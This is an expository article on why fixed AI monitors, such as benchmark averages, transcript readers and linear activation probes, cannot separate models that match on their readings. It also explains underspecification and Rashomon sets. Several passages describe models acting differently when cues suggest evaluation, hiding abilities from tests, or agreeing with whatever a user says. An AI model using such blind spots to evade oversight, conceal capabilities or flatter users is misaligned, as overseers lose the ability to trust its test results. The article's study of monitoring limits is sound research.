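# Blind spots of monitors that read fixed features when many models fit the same observations

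## What a fixed-projection monitor reads and what it discards

AI monitoring is the practice of checking what an AI system does or computes to catch behaviour that its developers do not want. A large language model accepts more possible prompts than people could ever type, and answering a single one involves billions of internal numbers, so every monitor works from a small selection, such as a test score, the text of a conversation, or some measurements inside the network. Developers often choose that selection before use and do not change it afterwards. A monitor whose verdict depends only on features chosen in advance is a fixed-projection monitor. The projection is the map from everything a model does or computes to the features that the monitor reads. The word comes from geometry, where a shadow is a projection of a solid, and many different solids cast the same shadow.

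Such monitors are in everyday use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered internal system with activation probes at the bottom, followed by a model-based reviewer, investigating agents and finally people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing. Static evaluations have a fixed projection by design, but an investigator who chooses each query based on the previous answer does not, and so falls outside the definition.

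### Three common monitors

A fixed-projection monitor uses a projection π to take readings π(f) from a model f, then applies a rule g that turns those readings into a verdict, g(π(f)). Three monitors that look very different have this form.

The simplest fixed-projection monitor is a benchmark average. The evaluator gives the model n fixed questions, marks each answer 1 or 0, and averages the marks. A rule such as "release if above 80%" turns the average into a decision. The average keeps the number of right answers but discards which ones they were. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80 fits more than 5 × 10²⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers, and it doesn't determine whether the model would get any other question right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared language models with compressed copies (versions shrunk to run with less computation) across 1,707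 combinations of model and task. The copy and the original had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right.

Averaging scores over several wordings of each question can still hide differences between models. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found pairs of models whose averages over rewordings were nearly equal. In these pairs, one model answered fewer questions correctly but did so however they were phrased, while the other succeeded on more questions but less consistently across wordings.

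A transcript reader is a person, or more often a second language model, that reads the text of an interaction and decides whether to flag it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes this setup with four variables: the prompt X, the chain of thought Z (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), the output O, and the attribute Y that the monitor should detect. Monitors of the prompt, the output and the chain of thought apply different projections to the same event. A monitor that gets only the prompt is the extreme case, because its reading of a given prompt is the same for every model. That doesn't matter for a filter against malicious users, but such a monitor would be useless for catching a misbehaving model.

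A linear probe works on activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard formula. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a middle layer of the network produces a vector xⱼ of d numbers. The probe multiplies it by a learned weight vector w and averages over the n tokens:

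score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ).

The probe raises a flag if the score, after a fixed rescaling, exceeds a threshold. The team's work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Changing xⱼ in any direction at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, and in d dimensions there are d − 1 independent directions like this. Averaging discards more information, since four tokens that score 0, 0, 0 and 8 give the same result as four that score 2 each. In a long prompt, averaging can therefore hide a short harmful passage, which is why Kramár and colleagues also built a probe that takes the highest-scoring token. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator deploys a score together with an aggregation rule and a threshold, and that each of these steps can merge cases that the previous step kept separate.

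So the monitor misses inputs that never come up, and on those that do, its reading leaves out most of what happened. No choice of g repairs either loss, because if π(f) = π(f′), then g(π(f)) = g(π(f′)). Mahran (2026) makes this argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception* for inputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart, and it also applies to models. A stronger reviewer can only make better use of what the transcript contains.

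### An example with one unknown coefficient

Take a model that receives three numbers and returns

y = 2·x1 + a·x2 + (3 − a)·x3,

where a is a number that training has set and the evaluator does not know. Suppose x2 and x3 come from two sensors on the same pipe, and in every input the evaluator has observed the two agree. Write t for their common value. Then

y = 2·x1 + a·t + (3 − a)·t = 2·x1 + 3·t,

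and a has dropped out. On the input (1, 2, 2) the model returns 8 if a is 0, 8 if a is 1.5, and 8 if a is −40. The observations fix the coefficient of x1 and the sum of the other two coefficients. Ten million more inputs with x2 = x3 would fix nothing further.

If one sensor fails and the input is (0, 1, 0), the output is a, which can be any number. More generally, the outputs of two versions of the model with coefficients a and a′ differ by (a − a′)·(x2 − x3). This difference is zero on every input the evaluator has observed, and it grows in proportion to the gap between the two sensor readings.

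When the data do not determine a, its value depends on how the model is trained. If the designer trains all three coefficients by gradient descent, the usual method, each step changes them slightly to reduce error. Because x2 and x3 always agree, every step changes their two coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1, they end at 1.9 and 1.1. The model's behaviour on (0, 1, 0) therefore depends on its starting weights, which depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run.

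The evaluator finds a by testing the model on (0, 1, 0), and then knows what the model does on every possible input. Testing it on (5, 7, 7) would reveal nothing about a, since every version returns 31. One test is enough because the model has a single free number and somebody knew which input to try, but neither is true of a large network.

The same cancellation occurs outside toy models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard epidemic model in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine only that difference. The early growth rate is 0.25 per day with either β = 0.5 per day and D = 4 days or β = 0.35 per day and D = 10 days, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected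 at once in the first case and about 36% in the second.

### Terms and notation

Two models are *monitor-equivalent* when they produce the same distribution of readings on a given monitor, that is, when P_f = P_f′, where P_f is the distribution of π(f). Readings can vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives nearly the same definition for rival hypotheses about a model's alignment and describes any benchmark as a bounded projection of behaviour. If a monitor only receives inputs with x2 = x3, models that differ only in *a* are equivalent.

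*Total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and two models are equivalent to a monitor when the TV between their distributions of readings is 0. According to *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026), an observer who must decide which of two equally likely models produced a reading will be wrong with probability at least ½(1 − TV). When TV is 0, the observer can do no better than a coin flip, which is a *balanced accuracy* of 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed. Repeating the same reading helps if and only if TV is above 0.

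A monitor's *blind spot* is the set of all triples (f, f′, x) in which the models f and f′ are monitor-equivalent (P_f = P_f′) but behave differently on input x (f(x) ≠ f′(x)). In the sensor example, it covers every input with x2 ≠ x3.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently elsewhere. Two predictors f and f′ can have equal test error, L(f) = L(f′), while f(x) ≠ f′(x) for some x outside the test set. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was practically equal on the standard test, but varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred,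 pixelated or otherwise corrupted pictures. Such pictures are *out-of-distribution*, meaning systematically different from the training data, whereas *in-distribution* inputs resemble it.

A *Rashomon set* contains all models in a class F whose measured error L is within a tolerance ε of the error of the best model, or of another reference model f*. In symbols, R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashōmon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) traces its use in machine learning to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001. When two members of the set disagree on a case, so that f(x) ≠ f′(x), the set shows *predictive multiplicity*, which researchers measure in several ways. Membership is a looser condition than monitor-equivalence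 because it allows a small gap in error, and it also depends on the analyst's choice of F and ε.

A question about a model is *identifiable* when the available observations are compatible with only one answer. For a question h, this means that P_f = P_f′ must imply h(f) = h(f′). Santos-Grueiro requires something stricter, that no other hypothesis fits the observations. Jiao and colleagues define identifiability relative to a task, which is more useful here. The sensor data determine what the model will return on (5, 7, 7) but not the value of *a*, so it makes little sense to call a model identifiable without naming the question.

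A *probe* in the broad sense is any single reading added to a monitor, whether a test input, an output channel, or a classifier on activations such as the linear probe. *Diverse probes* are those an evaluator chooses to separate models or situations that the existing probes do not. After a thousand inputs with x2 = x3, the input (0, 1, 0) is a diverse probe, but (5, 7, 7) is not because it also has x2 = x3.

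### Internal and behavioural differences

Models can also differ in ways that never affect their outputs. Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. Something similar happens in the sensor model if it computes b·x2 first and then multiplies the result by c, so that a = b·c. The versions with b = 1, c = 6 and with b = 2, c = 3 both have a = 6 and agree on every input, observed or not.

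The blind spot includes only behavioural differences, meaning differences in output on some input that the model could receive. Missing a purely internal difference does no harm, because no user could ever encounter it.

A monitor that reads activations can distinguish models that behave identically and still miss differences between models that behave differently. A probe on the intermediate value b·x2 gives different readings for b = 1, c = 6 and b = 2, c = 3, although the two versions behave identically. The same probe gives identical readings for b = 2, c = 3 and b = 2, c = 0.5, which return 6 and 1 on the input (0, 1, 0).

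Within one frozen model, the activations are a fixed function of the input, so, as Gao notes, they add no information for an observer who has the complete input and unlimited computation. Reading them with a probe may still take far less computation than working from the input. Across models the weights differ, so activations can carry information about a model that its observed outputs lack.

### Four views of the problem

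Researchers disagree about how much the blind spot matters and what can be done about it. Some argue that a monitor will always miss some differences, because models can match completely on a given fixed projection and differ elsewhere. Work on Rashomon sets supports the empirical claim that models with equal scores can be very different, and that ordinary training produces such models. Others hold that training produces mostly similar models, because shared data and methods lead separate runs to much the same solution. Still others argue that diverse probes can shrink the blind spot, even if no practical set removes it.

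## The view that some differences can never be detected

Some researchers hold that every practical fixed-projection monitor misses some differences between models, and that better analysis of its readings cannot change this. The claim follows logically from which features the monitor reads, so it applies no matter who or what analyzes the readings, whether a ten-line script, a panel of experts or a system far more capable than the model under test.

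### The factoring argument

Since a verdict has the form V(f) = g(π(f)), the proof takes two lines.

Suppose π(f) = π(f′).

Then V(f) = g(π(f)) = g(π(f′)) = V(f′).

The proof holds for any g, however much computation or outside information it uses, because g starts from the same readings in both cases. If readings vary at random, the same argument applies to their distributions, so when P_f = P_f′, each verdict is as likely for f as for f′. Mahran states the result as a lemma about anything that computes its answers from what it perceives, which covers a judge's mark, a monitor's flag and a model's report on itself.

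Jiao and colleagues also show the converse, so a question can be answered from the readings exactly when models merged by the projection always share the same answer. A lookup table with one entry per reading can then give the answer. The projection alone therefore determines which questions a monitor could ever answer, and g only affects how many of them it answers in practice. Jiao and colleagues present this result as standard mathematics and claim as their own only its use for diagnosing what an observer can know.

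Verification also faces separate computational limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably. This limit would remain even if the verifier had every weight of the model. Under the factoring argument, by contrast, unlimited computation doesn't help, but one more informative reading might.

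The computational results are also worst-case results, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), testing cannot assure safety, but a proof about a specific program can if four conditions hold, including a sound proof checker, a consistent theory and a mathematical definition that captures what people mean by safety. The factoring argument does not apply to such a proof because the proof starts from the program itself, not from a selection of readings.

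### Directions that a linear reading sends to zero

For linear readings it is possible to say exactly which differences are invisible. Let h be a vector of d numbers, such as a model's coefficients or its activations at one layer, and let W be a matrix with one row for each reading. The monitor receives Wh. If v is any vector with Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

so adding v changes nothing that the monitor receives. Conversely, if Wh = Wh′, then the difference h′ − h is itself a vector that W sends to zero. These vectors make up the *null space* of W, and its dimension is d minus the number of independent readings.

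The sensor model from the previous section fits this pattern. Its coefficients are

(2, a, 3 − a) = (2, 0, 3) + a·(0, 1, −1).

Inputs with x2 = x3 determine only the first coefficient and the sum of the other two. Adding any multiple of (0, 1, −1) to the coefficients changes neither, so every value of a fits the data. Two independent measurements of three coefficients leave one direction undetermined.

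How much this matters depends on what W is. If W is the network's own last layer, the part of h in W's null space has no effect on the output for that input, so the difference is purely internal and lies outside the blind spot. If W is a monitor's probe, later layers may well use the part of h in W's null space, and the difference can then affect behaviour.

The part of a network's internal state that its last layer ignores can still carry some information, which another projection can pick up. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) trained an image classifier that turns 192 internal numbers into 100 outputs, so at least 92 dimensions have no effect on the prediction. They also trained networks to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs, and read the ignored dimensions with random projections. Over training,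 these readings became slightly more informative about where the finished network would make errors. A nonlinear measure of the association rose from 0.009 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a linear measure did not rise. The association is faint, and they stress that the ignored part is not guaranteed to contain useful information.

### The total variation bound

Readings from good and bad systems usually overlap without matching exactly. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the limit for a monitor that reads a single transcript, and the same proof works for any reading. Let P_good and P_bad be the distributions of readings from good and bad systems, and let A be the set of readings that the monitor passes. It passes a share P_good(A) of the good cases and catches a share 1 − P_bad(A) of the bad ones. Therefore

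balanced accuracy = ½[P_good(A) + 1 − P_bad(A)]
= ½ + ½[P_good(A) − P_bad(A)]
≤ ½ + ½·TV.

The last step is the definition of TV. A monitor reaches the bound if it passes exactly the readings that are more probable from a good system than from a bad one. Deciding some cases by coin flip amounts to mixing several deterministic rules, and a mixture cannot do better than the best rule in it. As Xu says, the inequality is classical. It restates the minimum error of ½(1 − TV) from the previous section as an accuracy.

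Suppose a monitor flags 30% of runs from good systems and 40% of runs from bad ones. The total variation distance is 0.1, so no rule based on a single flag can average more than 55% accuracy across good and bad cases. Treating every flag as a sign of a bad system reaches that bound, because it catches 40% of the bad cases and passes 70% of the good ones. Passing everything catches none of the bad cases and passes all of the good ones, which averages 50%.

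More readings help here, as long as the runs are independent. The table shows the best balanced accuracy an evaluator can reach by counting flags.

| Independent runs | Flag rates 30% and 40% | Flag rates 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 85% | 50% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |

The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/TV², so a TV of 0.1 requires about a hundred runs and a TV of 0.001 about a million. This assumes the evaluator knows which flag rates to expect. Otherwise, the evaluator needs more runs, and Xu notes that the number also grows with the variety of possible readings.

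If a single reading has the same distribution for both systems, repeating it independently cannot tell them apart, because the probability of any series of readings is the product of the same factors in both cases. Jiao and colleagues prove that repetition neither removes an exact match nor creates one. They add that the result covers only repetitions of the same observation, so it does not rule out telling the systems apart by observing something else.

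Xu also separates this statistical limit from an older logical one. Suppose an assistant serves two customers and tells one of them a delivery address. Either a sound system or one that leaks one customer's data to the other could have produced that transcript, so no single transcript proves a leak. TV can still be above zero, though. If the reply gives a blood type where the address should be, a leak is a much better explanation than normal operation, and a monitor that can recognize addresses can easily beat chance. The logical result guarantees only that some pair of sound and leaky systems would match exactly.

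The bound does not explain every failure. Monitors also fall short because they lack background knowledge and because they use the reading poorly. The language-model monitors in Xu's experiments fell far below the bound even where TV was 1.

### Four kinds of invisible difference

A fixed-projection monitor cannot detect the following differences between models.

1. Behaviour on inputs that the evaluator never shows. Two calendar programs agree on every date in 2025, 2026 and 2027, and one of them crashes on 29 February 2028.
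2. Output channels or internal states that the projection drops. A judge who reads only the last line of a worked solution gives the same mark to a valid derivation of 7 and a flawed one.
3. Different individual failures with the same average. Two models each answer 90 of 100 medical questions correctly. One makes ten unrelated mistakes, and the other gets all ten questions about children's doses wrong.
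4. Relations between runs that no single run contains. A user says that a certain true claim is true, and the assistant agrees. An honest assistant would do this, and so would one that agrees with whatever the user says.

Unseen inputs are the hardest to deal with, because there will always be more of them than tests.

Dropped channels, the outputs a monitor doesn't read, are easier to count. In a worked example by Mahran, each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the answer sees one of ten values, each shared by two solutions. No rubric for reading the answer, however long, can tell those two apart. An internal state counts as a dropped channel only if it changes some output that the monitor doesn't read.

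Averaging discards information that the evaluator has already collected. Keeping the marks for each question would reveal the problem with children's doses without further testing. A monitor that tracks only how often each reading occurs also loses information. Suppose one model answers business letters formally and personal letters informally, and another does the reverse. If half the letters are business letters, both models write formally half the time. If 70% are business letters, the first model writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30%. Mahran proves more generally that such a monitor misses a change in a model's outputs under every possible mix of outputs only if the change leaves each individual reading the same.

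Some differences show up only when two runs are compared, so a longer transcript of one run cannot reveal them. To detect the agreeable assistant, Xu proposes asking again with the user's opinion reversed. The honest assistant gives the same verdict on the claim, while the agreeable one changes its answer. Researchers in formal methods call such a property a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that it takes two runs to show a violation. If replies are random and both kinds of assistant can produce every possible reply, no finite number of runs can distinguish them with certainty, and the evaluator must again collect evidence at the 1/TV² rate.

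The kinds overlap. The user's opposite opinion is also an input that the evaluator hadn't shown.

### Why a pass sets a floor and never a ceiling

Mahran applies the factoring argument to the model as well as to the evaluator. A model can respond only to differences that reach it, so if two inputs produce the same internal result, it must treat them alike. Comparing the differences the model can detect with those the evaluator can detect gives two theorems with opposite implications.

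Suppose the model treats two inputs as the same, but the evaluator distinguishes them and no reply is acceptable for both. The model then gives both inputs the same reply, so it fails on at least one. The evaluator will always detect this failure by trying both inputs.

Suppose the model distinguishes all the inputs the evaluator distinguishes, and perhaps more. On any test the evaluator can grade, which replies are acceptable depends only on the evaluator's distinctions. The model can identify which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to and give a reply that suits the group, so the test results don't reveal any finer distinctions it draws.

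A pass on every input therefore shows that the model draws at least the evaluator's distinctions. It does not show whether the model draws others, or how many.

For example, the judge sends each model the twenty worked solutions, reads only the final answer in each reply, and accepts the reply if that answer matches the one sent. One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, and another reads only the answer. Both reply with a valid solution that ends in the right digit, so both pass all twenty cases with identical replies. A third model also reads only the answer, but it mistakes 8 for 3. It gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it fails one of the two.

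A failure doesn't show the limit of a model's overall ability either. A fourth model that reads the reasoning perfectly but also mistakes 8 for 3 fails at the same place as the third, so the judge learns nothing about how well it reads the reasoning.

A judge gets no warning when it fails to distinguish two solutions, because they look identical to it, and a pass from a judge that is too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. Detecting finer differences takes a sharper evaluator, and pressing the model harder doesn't help. By Mahran's criterion, an added monitor helps only if it distinguishes some pair that the existing monitors cannot. A developer who infers from test behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is not deliberately concealing it.

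The floor concerns only whether a model tells inputs apart, not how skilled it is. A program that copies its input back passes the judge's test perfectly but can't do arithmetic. The evaluator must also try every input, which is easy with twenty inputs but impossible with natural language. If replies are random, a model that merges two inputs has at most a one in four chance of passing on both by luck, and repeating the pair five times brings this below one in a thousand. Mahran leaves open how the theory extends to models that tell inputs apart only roughly, as real networks often do.

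#### Probes that find nothing

The same reasoning applies to probes on activations. Let φ(s) be the internal representation that a model forms of input s, and let p be the probe. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, the representations must differ, since a function cannot return two values for one argument. But equal readings may come from either equal or different representations. Mahran's corollary is that equal readings prove the representations are equal only if the probe gives different readings for any two different representations that the model can produce.

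A linear probe with weights (1, 0) returns 3 for both of the representations (3, 5) and (3, −5). If a developer uses this probe to look for a dangerous distinction and finds nothing, they have ruled it out only in the first coordinate. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and a probe usually returns one number for each token or prompt. The probe could still preserve all the information if the representations that occur all lay along one suitable line, but somebody would have to show that they do. Even then, the conclusion would cover only the layer the probe reads.

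### Hypotheses that finite testing cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. A hypothesis θ about a model's alignment specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. An evaluation covers only a finite set of interactions, H_E. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on H_E.
- The model's behaviour may depend on cues that correlate with being under evaluation.
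- Two different hypotheses exist that agree on H_E and disagree elsewhere.

Therefore, no behavioural test confined to H_E can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of each observed interaction is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's replies, averaged over the possible cues. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so the data have the same distribution. All the hypotheses that match the true one in this way form its *indistinguishability set*, and passing the evaluation shows only that the model belongs to that set.

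A simulation illustrates the theorem. Agents cross a ten-by-ten grid that contains lava and a bridge. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails along the bridge, but only half the layouts in deployment do. The first agent always avoids the lava. The second avoids it where there are guardrails and takes a risky shortcut where there are few. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

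The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Once two hypotheses agree on everything observed, it follows easily that observation cannot separate them, and the proof would hold without any cues. The cues matter in practice because if a model can recognise a type of test, running more tests of that type adds little information about how it behaves elsewhere. They also point to a partial remedy, since tests that closely resemble real use limit how far behaviour in deployment can diverge from behaviour under evaluation. Santos-Grueiro shows that the TV between the two behaviours is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between what the model observes and which of the two situations it is in (how much one reveals about the other). If I is 0.005 nats (natural-log units), the TV is at most 0.1.

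### How far the assumptions hold

These results hold only if the class of models contains members that agree on the readings but differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro concedes that severely restricting the class, for instance to linear models, could make the hypotheses identifiable again. In the sensor example, a designer who knows that both sensors must count equally can set a = 3 − a, which leaves only a = 1.5. A comparable constraint is harder to write down for a large language model.

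One could object that training favours simple solutions and so excludes the awkward members of the class. Santos-Grueiro answers with a three-billion-parameter language model that learned, from about 1,500 examples, to give one label in one context and a different label in another. Because the examples explicitly taught this difference, the result shows that training can produce such a model when the data reward it, but it is little evidence that training would do so otherwise. The learned behaviour was also brittle. The model gave the intended label on every new prompt when the contexts had their original wording, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases after rewording.

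Exact equivalence is also a demanding condition, because any total variation distance above zero can be detected with enough repeated observations. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of unusually large activations in language models, describes the exact null space of a learned matrix as brittle and instead uses an approximate one, the directions that the matrix maps close to zero. A monitor that responds only slightly to a difference will still detect it eventually.

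Work on steering vectors shows how hard it is to find a change inside a real network that leaves its output exactly the same. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make its output more formal or polite, for example. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that outputs cannot identify a unique steering vector, at least while the effect of steering is close to linear, because adding any vector from the null space leaves the output unchanged. To test this in two models, they added random directions at right angles to the steering vector. Classifier scores for traits such as formality changed only negligibly on average.

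However, when Venkatesh and Kurapath added directions as long as the steering vector, the scores that the models assign to possible next words changed substantially. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, the extra direction shifted the scores by 40.9 units, compared with 43.7 for steering alone, so these directions were clearly not in the null space. They also estimated the size of the null space from the directions in which activations vary, but a direction with little variation can still strongly affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the low-variation directions match the null space.

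Exact matches occur with coarse readings and become rarer as the readings get finer. For example, most of Singh's compressed models that matched the original's accuracy got different questions right than the original did. A near match can be almost as much of a problem in practice, because few evaluators can do the roughly one million runs needed to detect a total variation distance of 0.001.

The last assumption is that the monitor stays fixed. An evaluator who chooses each question based on earlier answers can uncover differences that a fixed list would miss. But the evaluator still can't distinguish two models that would give the same answer to every question on every branch of the evaluator's plan. Adapting the questions changes which differences are invisible and may leave far fewer of them, but a finite plan doesn't cover every input.

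A developer also does not always need to identify the model, and the failure rate in actual use is much easier to estimate. If an evaluator draws 3,000 independent inputs from real use and finds no failures, the failure rate on such inputs is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whichever hypothesis is true. This bound is no longer guaranteed when the pattern of use changes, and it is too weak if a single failure in ten thousand would be a disaster.

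The theorems, the grid simulation and the two-context language model show that models can agree on every reading and differ elsewhere, but they don't show that such models are common. Mahran likewise says that the emulation theorem shows what a model could do, not what it will do. To find out how often ordinary training produces such models, researchers have to train many models in the usual way, select those with equal scores and compare their behaviour on other inputs.

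## The view that equal scores leave room for very different models

Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers consider it normal for flexible models to match on a test and differ elsewhere. They hold that the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well, is usually large and that its members can rely on different features and treat the same case differently. If so, a developer who chooses a model by its score alone leaves much of its other behaviour to chance.

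### Breiman's argument

Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect in an essay on how statisticians choose models. The simplest example is linear regression. An analyst who wants an equation with five of 30 candidate variables has about 140,000 to compare. The analyst normally keeps the one with the lowest error, but many others usually come within 1% of that error. Breiman gives three equations with about equal error, in which only one variable appears more than once.

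More flexible models behaved in the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, a decision tree could be quite different but have almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman criticised statisticians who read a fitted equation as a description of how nature works. If three equations fit equally well but use different variables, a good fit is no reason to believe any one of them. Rudin (2025) also concludes, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, that analysts could not determine which model generated the data. An evaluator who infers a model's general behaviour from a benchmark score makes a similar mistake.

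However, models that differ in form can still behave alike. Two equations with different variables give nearly the same predictions whenever those variables rise and fall together. To show that the choice of model matters, researchers had to measure how often equally good models give different predictions.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and model class reliance

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two of the standard measures, both starting from a baseline model f* and its Rashomon set R(ε).

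- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases that at least one model in R(ε) decides differently from f*.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases that any single model in R(ε) decides differently from f*.

Ambiguity is the number of people whose outcome depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy is the largest number of outcomes that would change if the developer replaced f* with a single competitor, so it cannot exceed ambiguity.

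Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people in four equal groups. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the groups right. Four classifiers reach that maximum.

| Features (x1, x2) | People | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| (0, 1) | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
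| (1, 0) | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | 25 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each classifier is right about 75 people, and any two disagree about 50. With A as the baseline, discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because for every group at least one of the other three disagrees with A.

Accuracy limits how large discrepancy can be. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined number of errors. This gives

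discrepancy ≤ 2·L(f*) + ε.

In the example, the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which the classifiers reach. For a baseline that is wrong on 1% of cases, with a tolerance of half a percentage point, the limit is 2.5%. Very accurate models can therefore disagree on only a small share of the cases used to measure their error, but the inequality doesn't limit how often they disagree on other inputs.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on a feature. They replace the feature's value in each case with the value from another case, which makes it useless for prediction, and divide the model's new error by its original error. A reliance of 1 means the model does just as well without the information, and a reliance of 2 means its error doubles. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models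 in the Rashomon set.

The sensor model y = 2·x1 + a·x2 + (3 − a)·x3 shows how wide this range can be. If the designer limits every coefficient to between −5 and 5, a can be at most 5, and it must be at least −2 because 3 − a can also be at most 5. Suppose the common sensor value t has variance 1 and is independent of x1, and the quantity to predict includes random noise of variance 1. Then the model has a mean squared error of 1 for every allowed value of a.

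Scrambling x2 replaces t with an unrelated value t′ and changes the output by a·(t′ − t). The difference between two independent values of variance 1 has variance 2, so the error rises to 1 + 2a². Since the original error was 1, the model's reliance on x2 is also 1 + 2a². This reliance is 1 for a = 0, 5.5 for a = 1.5 and 51 for a = 5. Model class reliance therefore ranges from 1 to 51 among models with identical scores.

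A narrow range of reliance on a feature among models that predict well can be reassuring. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. They computed how much any model in a flexible class could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores well, and concluded that neither was likely to be the dominant factor. This reasoning requires the class to include at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They also describe computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

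### Measurements on recidivism data

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight American data sets about rearrest and failure to appear in court. They used integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to search all linear classifiers within the tolerance, so their figures describe the whole Rashomon set.

On the COMPAS rearrest data, the best classifier, which served as the baseline, was wrong in 32.7% of training cases. Among classifiers at most one percentage point worse, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. The classifier that disagreed most with the baseline also changed 15.1% of decisions on held-out cases, where its error was 34.5%, compared with the baseline's 33.4%. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by group. For predictions of violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white Americans.

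More recent work found less disagreement. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk-scoring tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They collected 78 scoring models with similar accuracy but substantially different coefficients. Two models drawn at random still gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

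Equally accurate models can agree much less than this. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest average agreement that a group of models can have, given their error rates. For 78 models that are each wrong on 30% of cases, that minimum is 57%. The Catalan models agreed much more often because they mostly made the same mistakes.

Singh and Castillo conclude that having many similarly accurate models need not mean severe disagreement, but their figures are closer to the earlier ones than this suggests. Their 91% agreement means that two models disagree on 9% of people on average, whereas the 17% on the COMPAS data is the worst case that an exact search could find. Their models all agree on 70% of people, which corresponds to an ambiguity of about 30%. They used only 78 models, and adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it.

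The Catalan models also had to have non-negative coefficients, so that progress in rehabilitation never raised a person's risk score, and similar error rates across groups. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have excluded some models that would have disagreed, but they did not test this by removing the conditions.

### From error rates to monitors

A monitor can measure more than error. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) uses a definition of multiplicity that allows any number of metrics. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are within a chosen tolerance of each other on every listed metric but differ by more than a chosen amount on some further metric.

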